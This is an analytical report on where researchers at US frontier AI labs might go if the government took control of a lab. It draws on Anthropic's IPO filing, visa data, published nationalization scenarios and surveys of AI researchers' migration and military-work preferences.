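# Where AI researchers would go if the US government took control of a frontier lab

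## The question and the people it concerns

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the limit of current capabilities. The best-known American-owned ones are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, a unit of Google based in London. If the US government took control of one of these companies, some of its researchers would resign and others might lose their jobs. They would take their knowledge of how to build advanced AI with them, and it would matter a good deal to the government whether they took it to another American company or to China.

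"Government control" here covers any arrangement in which the state directs a lab's work, staffing or releases. Nationalization is the strict version, in which the state owns the company or a controlling share of it. Soft nationalization builds up through contracts, export rules, security requirements and equity stakes, without full state ownership. A nationalized lab gets a new owner on a known date, and a researcher can decide that week whether to stay. Under soft nationalization, the employer keeps its name while the rules on projects, publications and colleagues gradually tighten, so departures would probably spread over years and be hard to attribute to any one cause.

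No US government has nationalized a frontier lab, so nobody has seen how a lab's staff would react. Older American seizures are a poor guide. When President Truman took over the steel mills in 1952, the value was in the mills themselves. A lab also has physical assets, chiefly computers and the files that hold its trained models, but much of its value lies in what a fairly small number of people know how to do next, and those people can quit. Any forecast of where they would go has to rely on how similar people have behaved in situations that only partly resemble this one.

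### Three forms of control, four destinations

Where researchers would go depends heavily on whether the government takes over one frontier lab or all of them. Under one-lab control, rivals stay private, so a researcher who dislikes the new owner can do nearly the same work for a competitor, often without moving house. Under all-lab control, there are no private US frontier labs to move to. Researchers could still join other US technology firms or found a company, but a government that had just taken over every frontier lab would be unlikely to let a new one develop outside its control. Those who left the labs but stayed in the country would usually have to give up frontier work.

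Citizens-only control bars foreign nationals from frontier work, whoever owns the labs. It could be imposed alone or with either of the other two. A milder version has already happened, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Under citizens-only control, the government rather than the researcher decides who leaves. The number of people excluded would depend on details, especially whether permanent residents could still do frontier work.

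Researchers who leave could go to other US firms, start-ups, allied and other third countries, or China. This list leaves out people who stop working or who go to a university or a charity. Such exits used to be too rare in technology to matter, but they may matter at a company whose staff have recently become very rich.

### Counting the leavers

Two separate quantities decide how many people arrive anywhere. The exit rate is the share of a lab's researchers who leave within a stated period. The destination share is the proportion of those leavers who go to a given place. So:

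leavers to a destination = researchers × exit rate × destination share

If a lab has 1,000 researchers, 20% leave within a year, and 5% of those who leave go to China, then 10 researchers go to China (1,000 × 0.20 × 0.05). A headline could accurately report that a fifth of the researchers had quit, even though only 1% had gone to China.

The two rates are also linked. People leave more readily when they have somewhere good to go, so private rivals raise the exit rate but keep most of the leavers in the country. Removing those rivals can reduce resignations and still increase emigration. The figures below are invented to illustrate this for 1,000 researchers over one year.

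| Case | Exit rate | Leavers | Share of leavers going abroad | Number going abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-lab control | 30% | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| All-lab control | 10% | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Citizens-only control: 400 foreign nationals | 100% | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| Citizens-only control: 600 citizens | 5% | 30 | 10% | 3 |

In the citizens-only case, the sum has to be calculated separately for each group, because an average over citizens and foreigners would describe neither. This also applies, though less strongly, to the other two cases, because a Canadian with a green card, an Indian on a temporary visa and a US citizen face different choices. The sum is also crude because it counts everyone equally. Ten people who know how a lab trains its best model could matter more than a hundred who know how to run its website.

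### Who works at the labs

Anthropic is the easiest lab to describe because it had to publish a prospectus (the S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public). It had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. That total includes salespeople, lawyers and accountants. Job titles don't help much in identifying the researchers, because the company uses "Member of Technical Staff" for anyone from a new researcher to a senior executive, according to Mint's *Anthropic's lowest-paid H-1B hire still earns over ₹1 crore*. If between a third and a half of the staff did technical work on models, that would be about 1,800 to 2,650 people. That share is an assumption, so the estimate is only good to an order of magnitude.

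The share born abroad is even harder to estimate. China and India are the largest foreign countries of origin among AI researchers in the United States, but national patterns may not hold at a single company. Rahman found in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (2026) that Anthropic had 219 people approved for H-1B visas, the temporary visa for specialized jobs, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That is about 4% of the current headcount, which surely understates the share of foreign nationals because it omits permanent residents, recent graduates working on student visas, and holders of the O-1 visa for people of "extraordinary ability". The figure also covers more than researchers, since the roughly 80 H-1B roles that Mint describes from the first half of fiscal 2026 include some in accounting and marketing as well as reinforcement-learning research.

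Anthropic and OpenAI are sponsoring more foreign workers, though how many they employ is less clear. Anthropic's certified H-1B applications rose from 10 in the second quarter of fiscal 2025 to 59 a year later, and OpenAI's from 20 to 63, according to Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAi are filing for more H 1B*. Google's fell by 64% over the same period. Raghu Shivakumar, a recruiter quoted in the article, called the government's $100,000 visa fee "a rounding error" compared with what a lab loses by missing the right researcher. Anthropic and OpenAI were therefore becoming more exposed to citizens-only control while the government was trying to restrict skilled immigration.

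Anthropic told investors that talent was "one of our most important advantages" and warned that immigration changes "may inhibit our ability to recruit and retain highly qualified employees", according to *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It also gave a more unusual warning, which Rahman reports too, that its public positions on AI policy could bring "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", meaning that a government might use employees' immigration status to put pressure on the company.

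Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic's list fills 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Failure to keep key staff is among the more mundane entries. The warnings show that the company's lawyers thought such losses plausible enough to disclose, but they don't show what share of staff would leave.

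### What the share listing changed

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026 at $83 a share. At that price, its employees' stock was worth about $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. The shares closed the first day at $97.17.

Individual holdings vary widely around the average, but the filing does not disclose them, so the available figures come from outside models. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated that 598 employees other than the founders would hold at least $100 million, about 2,800 would hold more than $10 million, and 5,100, nearly the whole staff, would hold more than $1 million. CNBC put the $100 million group at 400, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster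 IPO* (2026). The research firm Sacra estimated that 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million in vested stock. Even on CNBC's count, about one employee in thirteen could live on their capital indefinitely.

Wealth of this kind can make it easier or harder to leave an employer, depending on whether it has vested. Technology companies usually grant stock that vests in portions at regular intervals, commonly over four years. Employees who resign keep their vested stock and lose the rest, so unvested stock gives them a reason to stay. Vested wealth makes leaving easier because its owner no longer needs the salary and can fund a company or stop working.

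Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September, of which about $73 billion had vested, The Business Times reports. Staff would forfeit the other $46 billion or so if they left before it vested, and that excludes other kinds of stock grant. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said very few employees had left and that staff understood what they would give up by going, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. But he was describing a company run by its founders and rising fast in value, so its low attrition in 2026 is weak evidence of how many people would stay at a lab run by a general or a cabinet secretary.

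The two effects also apply to different people. At least four-fifths of the staff joined after the end of 2024, and on an ordinary four-year schedule most of their stock has yet to vest. The few hundred who joined earlier have the least financial reason to stay. Options granted through 2023 had an average exercise price (what the holder pays for each share) of 52 cents, and a large part of those grants has probably vested. These early employees include many of the people with the longest experience building the company's models, so the exit rate could be modest overall but much higher among the researchers a government would most want to keep.

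Not all of this wealth is available to spend. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and up to another 35% after the company reports its results for fiscal 2026. Some have also promised part of their shares to charity. Staff hired before mid-May 2024 can pledge up to half their vested shares, and the company adds three for every one, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. Still, a foreign government's relocation bonus means little to someone with tens of millions of dollars, who may care much more about the chance to run a laboratory with ample computing power or to work beside old colleagues.

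A government takeover would change how much researchers lose by resigning. Suppose a researcher holds $20 million in vested stock and $10 million in unvested stock. Resigning today costs $10 million. If news of a takeover halves the share price, resigning costs $5 million, and if the new owner cancels unvested grants, it costs nothing. A government that wanted people to stay would have to protect the unvested stock or replace it with something of equal value, and civil-service pay scales are not designed for that.

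### How live the prospect is in late 2026

Soft nationalization includes orders, conditions and equity stakes, and Washington has so far acted on the labs mostly through the first two. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists the disputes still open after the 2026 orders against it, including a court case over a Pentagon blacklisting, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the chance that export controls return. An analysis published by Lawfare describes how officials might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private production, to demand Claude without Anthropic's usage restrictions, on the theory that this is the same product on different terms. Equity stakes also have a recent precedent, since the government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025.

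*Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Keith Porcaro, 2026) argues that the government might be able to take control of Anthropic without the expense of full ownership. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, but puts little limit on what it may take, company stock included. Porcaro imagines a firm with 100 million shares at $2 each. Taking all of them would cost $200 million, but 51% would bring the same control for $102 million. The price can fall much further when voting rights are separate from financial rights, as they almost entirely are at Anthropic. A single "Class F" share, held by a company that belongs to the founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a "Class T" share lets a trust appoint most of the board. Neither share has any claim on the firm's profits. A government that took just those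 two shares would control Anthropic, and might owe far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation at which the company hoped to go public.

The weak point is the price, because a court could decide that control of Anthropic is worth a great deal regardless of what the two shares earn. Porcaro concedes that judges might be suspicious of the manoeuvre. Shareholders would sue, and they could argue that a president needs approval from Congress first. He adds that "engineers could flee", and thinks a seizure is unlikely any time soon. He also suspects that the prospectus omits this particular risk. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it does mention nationalization of the company's technology, but that is different from seizing its controlling shares.

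If the company that holds the founders' share has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share is worth nothing, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Unless the government rewrote that clause, a walkout by the founders might trigger the transition and eventually make part of what the government had seized worthless.

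More than one firm has the weakness Porcaro describes. OpenAI's controlling nonprofit holds 26% of the stock and appoints the whole board, and founders and other leaders at Google's parent, Alphabet, hold shares with ten votes each. How the government took control could matter to researchers as much as whether it did. If it bought every share, their vested stock would turn into cash and they would be free to leave. If it took only the controlling shares, they would still hold stock in a company run by the state, and the stock's price would depend on how many of their colleagues stayed.

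## Published forecasts and scenarios

Many people have forecast whether the US government will take control of advanced AI, but few have said what the labs' staff would do next. Most of those who have wrote only a sentence or two about it while making another point.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports forecasts from a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. They estimated the probability that a government-led project would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that someone builds it in the United States by 2035. A project counted as government-led if officials decided when training started and stopped and the government acquired the finished model. The average estimate was 34%, with an average 90% confidence interval from 11% to 61%. The forecasting site Metaculus gave 13%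 on a similar question with looser definitions.

The participants also split the 34% among five routes. The last column is an inference from how the workshop defined each one.

| Route | Probability | Would private rivals remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium of several labs | 14% | Few or none |
| One private contractor | 9% | Yes |
| Government laboratory | 4% | Unclear |
| Company nationalized partway through the work | 4% | Probably |
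| Company legally compelled to do the work | 3% | Yes |

The three routes that single out one company add up to 16%, against 14% for a consortium. The group therefore gave roughly equal weight to futures in which a researcher can move to a competitor and futures in which that may be impossible. The 4% for nationalization covers only a takeover while a company is building this one system. If the government seized a company before the final project began, that would count as a government laboratory, and a seizure after the system was finished wouldn't count at all.

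The workshop had no question about how many employees would leave or where they would go. Participants mentioned departures only when explaining why they thought a route was unlikely. One wrote that nationalization might backfire if many employees resigned in protest, and one, possibly the same person, wrote that employees of a legally compelled lab might move to another private company or a foreign competitor. There were eleven participants, and neither comment included a number. Another participant pointed out that military or intelligence control might shut out foreign nationals. The group thought such control was 46% likely if a government-led project succeeded.

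### A lab under growing pressure

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, gives the fullest account of who would leave and in what order. jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, imagines how Anthropic's February 2026 dispute with the Pentagon might escalate. The story is meant as a thought experiment rather than a prediction, and jhallard sets the law aside on the assumption that a government that cares enough can change it.

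The government first asks to use a Claude model it already has without some of the contract's restrictions, and it gets its way by invoking its priority as a customer under the Defense Production Act. Within a few months competitors have better models, so the government seeks Anthropic's newest one. The new model refuses some of the work, including requests that might contribute to automated killing and requests to sort intercepted emails that might belong to Americans. A new contract can't fix this, because Anthropic trained the refusals into the model. The government now needs to direct the lab's research, and after a legal fight it forces Anthropic to train a version that complies.

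In jhallard's scenario, the lab delivers but takes twice as long as usual. People stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves, and three or four important people resign within a month. jhallard expects senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended, to resign first because they have strong convictions, they have enough money to give up their unvested stock, and the forced retraining affects their work most directly.

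The resignations force the lab to reorganize its research teams, which slows its other projects too. Investors notice senior people leaving a company in open conflict with the executive branch. Anthropic, which in the essay is far from profitable and owes billions of dollars for computing power, can no longer raise the money it depends on. The government guarantees its commitments and asks for board seats in return. Classified projects follow, and security clearances divide the staff by who may know about them. By then the stock has fallen so far that people who joined for the money also leave and competitors recruit them, so the government ends up in control of a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

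Anthropic has already experienced the early part of the essay's scenario. The Pentagon blacklisted it, and the Commerce Department restricted its models in June, yet it reportedly lost very few employees. This is consistent with the essay, in which researchers start resigning only after the government forces them to change a model. The financial part of the scenario looks weaker, because investors pushed Anthropic's shares up on their first day of trading even though its prospectus described its political troubles at length. But those investors were valuing a company in a dispute with the government, and a takeover could frighten them much more.

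The essay's scenario ends with the frontier moving to domestic competitors, foreign labs or open-source projects, without specifying which. Domestic competitors are the obvious choice for people who leave over money, since California lets employees join a rival freely. It is harder to predict where the alignment researchers would go. If they resigned over what the government made their lab do, they would want an employer the government was unlikely to treat the same way, and that might rule out the other frontier labs too.

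The essay then widens from one lab to the industry and describes four states in which things might settle:

1. The government backs a cooperative lab that is behind the frontier. Its rivals can't compete with a state-backed firm, and progress slows.
2. Several labs compete to be the government's most accommodating partner. The frontier stays in the United States, but officials' priorities distort the research.
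3. Talent and capital leave for offshore labs, open-source projects and countries that aren't trying to control the technology.
4. The government waits until AI does so much of the research that the labs no longer depend on people who could resign, and then takes control with little resistance.

Researchers leave the country only in the third scenario, and jhallard does not name a country that would receive them. jhallard considers the fourth perhaps the most likely over longer periods. The essay also describes how the government could steer researchers between American labs without taking over any of them. It could require clearances for some AI work and exempt favored companies, or speed up visas for those companies' staff. A researcher on a temporary visa might then change employers because the government had made another company safer to work for.

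One of the essay's examples counts against the third outcome. Meta hired top researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but in early 2026 it still hadn't caught up with the leading US labs. The essay's explanation is that a good team depends on a particular mix of people, leadership and purpose. If Meta couldn't catch up by hiring from labs a few miles away, a new lab in another country would probably need many more than a handful of top researchers, and they would need to arrive together.

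### Reasons to stay

Other writers expect a government project to keep most of the people it needs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicts some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, the leading labs merge more or less voluntarily, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site. He doubts that the researchers will literally work for the military, and expects an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

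Aschenbrenner relies mainly on duty and friendship to bring researchers to the government site. He writes that those who get the call will have a duty "to serve the free world". He says nothing specific about pay, beyond a joke about how much researchers earn now and an admission that the site won't have the same comforts. He thinks it won't be so bad because the same small circle of people will spend their weekends together. The security rules include extreme vetting, constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave". Rival employers aren't a factor in his scenario because the merger has absorbed them.

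The chapter doesn't say where people would go if they refused to join the project or the project didn't want them. The second group could be much larger. Anthropic alone probably has well over a thousand people doing technical work on models, so if all the merged labs shared a few hundred places, most researchers would be left out. Situational Awareness predicts that private companies will build civilian products once the most dangerous period has passed. That would give many of these people jobs in the United States, though perhaps not soon, and not on the most advanced models.

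An appeal to national duty also works best on citizens. Aschenbrenner wants Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democratic allies to join the effort, which might allow some of their nationals to take part. This would not help Chinese researchers, and it could help Indian researchers only if he counted India as an ally.

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, also expect many of the best researchers to stay. For the consultancy Gladstone AI, they spent a year interviewing over 100 people, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They recommend moving research to sites far from cities. They accept that some people won't want to live there under close surveillance, but suspect that many of the best would put up with it "rather than be left behind", because they regard the work as a calling.

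Some staff may welcome a takeover. During a tour of one lab, a researcher took Jeremie Harris aside and asked him to recommend nationalizing frontier research, and at least one other person made the same request. But the Harrises' contacts included whistleblowers who already thought the labs' security was dangerously poor, so their support for nationalization may not be typical. The prediction about who would stay is the Harrises' own judgment, and they don't report how many of the researchers they interviewed shared it.

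Their plan would also force out some researchers who want to stay. A senior researcher at a leading lab told them that "well over 50%" of frontier lab researchers were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. Lawfare puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading labs at up to 70%. Both figures include people who have since become US citizens, so neither is the share that a citizens-only rule would exclude.

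Harris and Harris don't propose such a rule. They want to expand a program that lets US national laboratories employ foreigners, and to replace the standard security clearance with a faster and more thorough check. An executive order would let labs dismiss employees based on that check without facing lawsuits. They call the question of what to do with researchers who fail it a hard choice, say that executive powers and other tools could help, and black out the details. In their discussion of personnel, they don't say where these researchers would go.

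That gap is awkward because the same discussion explains why the destination matters. Lab researchers told the Harrises that some individual insights could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. jhallard emphasizes the know-how spread across a team, which no individual could take to another lab. Both could be right, since a researcher who joined a Chinese lab could hand over a valuable technique and still be unable to recreate the team that would have found the next one. If so, a government that dismissed hundreds of people to protect its secrets would leave those secrets with people it no longer employed.

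These writers disagree more about pay than about patriotism. Most of the energy, defense and national security specialists who spoke to the Harrises doubted that the government could run such a project day to day, so the plan is a public-private partnership in which investors continue to earn returns. Labs could presumably keep paying their researchers partly in stock. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would instead bring pay into line with the civil service. They write that employees who objected could go elsewhere, if any remaining private labs could still afford much higher salaries.

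Schneier and Sanders's proposal is one of the few sources that name a destination, but it assumes an unusual scenario. They propose nationalization only if stock market investors decide that the labs aren't worth much. Employees' shares would have lost most of their value by then, and rival labs would probably be cutting pay as well, so relatively few people might leave over civil-service salaries. Far more would leave if the government took over a thriving company whose employees were already rich and whose competitors were hiring.

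The number of rival employers depends partly on how many projects the government allows. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single merged project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work) with several separate ones. Its best guess, held with great uncertainty, is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power. It discusses secrecy only in terms of protecting models from theft, arguing that one project could have better defenses but might attract more serious attacks. It doesn't discuss patriotism, pay, or whether researchers would leave and where they would go.

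Two of Forethought's suggestions would nevertheless change researchers' options. The government could provide or require strong security at several labs, which would leave researchers free to move among them. If the labs are merged anyway, the central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models close to the state of the art with private companies, which would refine and sell them. Forethought proposes this to limit the project's power, but it would also let someone who quit the state project do nearly frontier work for a private American employer, even after the government had taken over every frontier lab. A government worried about researchers emigrating might want the arrangement for that reason alone.

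### The claim that AI would move offshore

Critics of forcing AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund say it would chill investment and "drive AI development offshore", according to TNW's *Most Americans now say the public should own half of the big AI companies*. The article doesn't name these critics or cite evidence for their claim. It also reports a June 2026 survey in which 69% of 1,690 US adults supported forcing such a transfer.

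In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024) asks what would stop AI work from moving to countries that don't regulate it like a public utility. Lockwood argues that if the industry needs only space, power, cooling and money, several places outside the United States would be attractive, and adds that American politics has become volatile. This is a fair argument that someone could build the data centers elsewhere, but it doesn't show that researchers would follow. They might care more about schools, visas and who else was going.

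"AI development" here could refer to companies, computers or people. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that a whole company would struggle to move because the government could block the transfer of its money and models. People can move more easily than companies, but none of these critics counts how many researchers have left a country because its government took control of their employer.

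Two organizations that oppose government stakes in AI companies predict harm from state control, but not emigration. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer predicts that officials would pick winners, protect established firms and weaken the country's competitive position. NetChoice's *The Siren Song of AI Nationalization* predicts that bureaucracy would halt progress. A lab could fall behind even if all its researchers stayed, so evidence that state control slows innovation doesn't show that people would emigrate.

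There is better evidence that customers might leave than that researchers would. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that unpredictable American controls make Chinese open models, which anyone can download and run, more attractive abroad. Lawfare points out that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, a Chinese open model. Jobs could eventually follow the customers, but Singapore's switch to a Chinese model doesn't in itself give a researcher in San Francisco a reason to move.

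The Cairo Review warns that a nationalized Chinese lab could lose its best researchers and fall behind, even with privileged access to state computing power. It expects both the US and Chinese governments to prefer indirect control, in China's case partly because of such risks. It does not say where the staff of an American lab would go if the US government took control. If China also took over a lab, some of its researchers might look abroad at the same time as the Americans, and Americans considering China would have less reason to go there.

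### If AI does the research

Near the end of the essay, jhallard questions its main assumption, that researchers can resist the government because they are hard to replace. Every frontier lab is trying to automate their work. Support, operations and finance jobs go first, followed by software engineering. Core researchers may come last, or may prove impossible to replace. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, but one that depended on 15 executives overseeing automated research would look more like a defense contractor, which the government has decades of practice managing. The government can replace executives, investigate them or threaten them with personal liability.

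When the essay appeared, it was not yet known whether AI could take over the judgment of core researchers. AI was further along in coding. Lab insiders had told Harris and Harris that AI was writing as much as half of their lab's code in February 2025, and that they expected the share to reach three-quarters by the end of that year. In late 2026 the evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimization tasks.

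An AI that codes well may or may not be able to replace the judgment of senior researchers. jhallard allows that a lab's last 50 people might keep enormous leverage indefinitely, or that the number of irreplaceable researchers might shrink faster than anyone expects. If those 50 kept their leverage, a government could lose most of the lab's staff with little harm and still depend on the 50, who might resign. The fourth outcome requires AI to replace most of those 50 too.

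Departures would still matter even if AI did much of the research. Automation reduces what a lab loses when someone resigns, because its AI can do more of that person's work, but it may not reduce what the next employer gains. A Chinese lab with weaker models could still learn a great deal in a ten-minute conversation with someone who knows how an American lab trains its best model. A start-up might gain even more, since a few experienced people with access to strong AI can now do work that used to need a large team. A government that controlled the labs could refuse the start-up that access, but a lab in another country with good models of its own could provide it.

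The fourth outcome also requires patience from the government, but jhallard thinks political incentives push it to act now. If researchers' bargaining power is shrinking every few months, those who want their resignation to change anything have a reason to resign early, perhaps at the first serious sign of a takeover.

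## What researchers say they would do

None of the survey questions described below mentions a government taking over a lab. The closest surveys covered moving abroad, working for the Pentagon, and leaving the country over cuts to science.

### Countries AI researchers had in mind

The most detailed answers about destinations date from 2019, before Anthropic or the Chinese lab DeepSeek existed. In *Skilled and Mobile*, Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues (2021) describe a survey they sent that September and October to 3,030 researchers with papers at two leading AI conferences, of whom 524 (17%) completed it. From a list that excluded the country they lived in, respondents picked the countries they had "a greater than 25% likelihood of moving to for work or study" within three years. *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the fuller results.

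| Possible destination | Share of respondents living elsewhere who picked it |
|---|---|
| United States | 58% |
| United Kingdom | 35% |
| Canada | 28% |
| Switzerland | 25% |
| France | 16% |
| China | 10% |
| Singapore | 8% |
| Japan | 6% |
| Australia | 6% |

Respondents could pick several countries, and the 35% for Britain includes researchers living in Germany or China as well as the United States. The figures therefore don't show what share of people leaving American labs would go to each country.

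US residents were the least inclined to move, with 37% picking no country. The other 63% or so each thought they had a better than one-in-four chance of moving to at least one country. If their estimates were right, at least 16% of the US residents would have emigrated within three years (0.63 × 0.25). That would be very fast, given that only about a quarter of US-trained scientists ever leave, according to *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025).

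Overall, 10% of respondents saw at least a one-in-four chance that they would move to China, but the share was about half among those with a first degree from China and around 5% among everyone else. If only US citizens could work at the lab, the number of people who went to China would therefore depend heavily on how many of those excluded were Chinese. The respondents' views may have changed since 2019, as Chinese labs have improved and the United States has become less welcoming. In a 2021 survey that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. This suggests that some would see a citizens-only rule as confirming their suspicions, though it doesn't show that they would leave.

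Zwetsloot and colleagues also asked what mattered in choosing a country. Professional opportunities mattered to 91% of respondents, lifestyle and culture to 79%, the destination's political climate to 66%, and personal relations there to 60%. Just under half cared how easily they could immigrate. Only 24% mentioned immigration difficulties where they already lived, but this rose to 40% among US residents who had earned their first degree abroad.

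Professional opportunities would probably draw more researchers abroad if the government took control of every US frontier lab rather than just one, but only if another country had frontier work to offer. A reputation for good science isn't enough to attract them. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite a 2012 poll of *Nature* readers in which more than 60% expected China to be doing the best biological and physical science by 2020, but only 8% said they would move there.

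The sample poorly represents the people a takeover would affect. Of the respondents whose employer was known, 360 worked only in academia and 109 only in industry. Academics move between countries for fellowships and temporary posts, and few would forfeit millions of dollars in unvested stock by leaving.

Researchers who have already left the United States can describe a real decision rather than a hypothetical one. For *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed people with AI doctorates from US universities in 2019. When they started their degrees, 93% had planned a career in the United States. Among those who later left the country, 58% said job opportunities abroad were highly relevant to the decision, 57% said family and friends were, and 33% blamed the US immigration system. Some of these reasons,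 such as being near family, would stay the same whoever owned the lab.

### Objecting to military work

CSET also surveyed AI professionals at US companies about Pentagon-funded work (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*). It sent the survey to about 4,000 people between March and May 2020, and only 160 (4%) replied. The main question was whether they "generally feel negative, neutral, or positive" about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding. Nearly 40% were neutral, 38% were positive and just under a quarter were negative.

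Respondents' willingness to work on a Pentagon contract varied widely with its purpose. Each respondent read about one imaginary contract that their employer might bid for. Among those who read about predicting extreme weather to help US disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on the contract, compared with 42% of those who read about augmented-reality headsets to make US soldiers more effective in battle, though only 19 people read the headset version.

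Respondents also chose what they would do if their employer bid for the contract. The most common choice for the battlefield projects was to avoid working on them. Public protest and resigning or threatening to resign were among the least popular.

This is mildly reassuring for a government that wants to keep a lab's staff, but an employee can avoid a project only if the company has other work for them. Most of the respondents worked for companies with more than 10,000 employees, where changing teams is fairly easy. Under soft nationalization, a researcher at a frontier lab might still be able to move from a classified team to a commercial one. If officials directed all the lab's research, researchers could avoid working for them only by leaving, and resignations could be much more common than the survey suggests.

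Of the 75 people who answered a question about trust, more than three-quarters had at least a fair amount of trust in their own employer to develop AI in the public interest, but only a minority trusted the US government or military that much. A takeover would therefore give staff an owner that fewer of them trusted. Among people who already felt positive about Pentagon work, 40% said that a greater foreign threat would make them more willing to do it, compared with 9% of those who felt negative. The appeal to duty in *Situational Awareness* might therefore work mainly on researchers who already view such work positively.

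The CSET survey is most relevant to one-lab control and to soft nationalization through contracts. It is less useful for citizens-only control, since 81% of respondents who reported their citizenship were Americans. It is also more than six years old, and too few people replied to show how common these views are at a frontier lab today.

### Petitions by lab staff

In February 2026, Google and OpenAI employees began signing a petition called "We Will Not Be Divided". Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon was seeking the same permission from Anthropic's rivals. The petition called on the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing.

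More than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed the open letter by 5:30 p.m. Pacific time on February 26 (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). The total later passed 450, including almost 400 from Google (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). A Korean news report gives a total of 957 on March 4 (Kim, *“우리는 분열하지 않는다” 구글·오픈AI 직원 957명 집단 반발*, 2026). That is less than half a percent of the two companies' combined staff, though most of Google's employees don't work on AI.

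The signatories asked their employers to refuse. They didn't promise to leave if their employers agreed, and hardly any are known to have left. OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. By March 10 it had lost at least one employee over the dispute, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. Similarly, in 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, but Fortune (2026) reports that only a few resigned.

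Google gave up the Maven contract, so the employees who stayed got what they wanted. Some of its AI staff still hope to influence the company from inside. In May 2026, Google DeepMind employees were trying to form a union over its military contracts. These efforts make sense while the company can refuse the government. After a takeover it couldn't, and people who would have signed a petition might resign instead.

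Lab staff have also petitioned for government involvement. In July 2026, Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that more than 1,100 employees of nearly a dozen AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed. Supporting such an effort does not mean wanting the government to own the labs, but a takeover that officials presented as a way to slow a dangerous race might drive out fewer people than one meant to produce weapons.

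### Scientists considering emigration

The newest surveys about emigration cover scientists in general. In March 2025, *Nature* asked its readers whether they were US researchers "considering leaving the country following the disruptions to science" under the Trump administration. Of roughly 1,600 respondents, 75.3% said they were, Eos reports. The share was highest among postgraduate researchers, at 79%, and most of those considering leaving were looking to Canada and Europe, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Poll* (2025).

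*Nature* recruited respondents through its website, newsletter and social media, so the poll has no response rate. A *Nature* editor said the sample did not represent US researchers as a whole (Rascius, 2025, *75% of scientists in US weigh leaving amid Trump 'disruptions to science'*). People who were angry or worried had more reason to take part.

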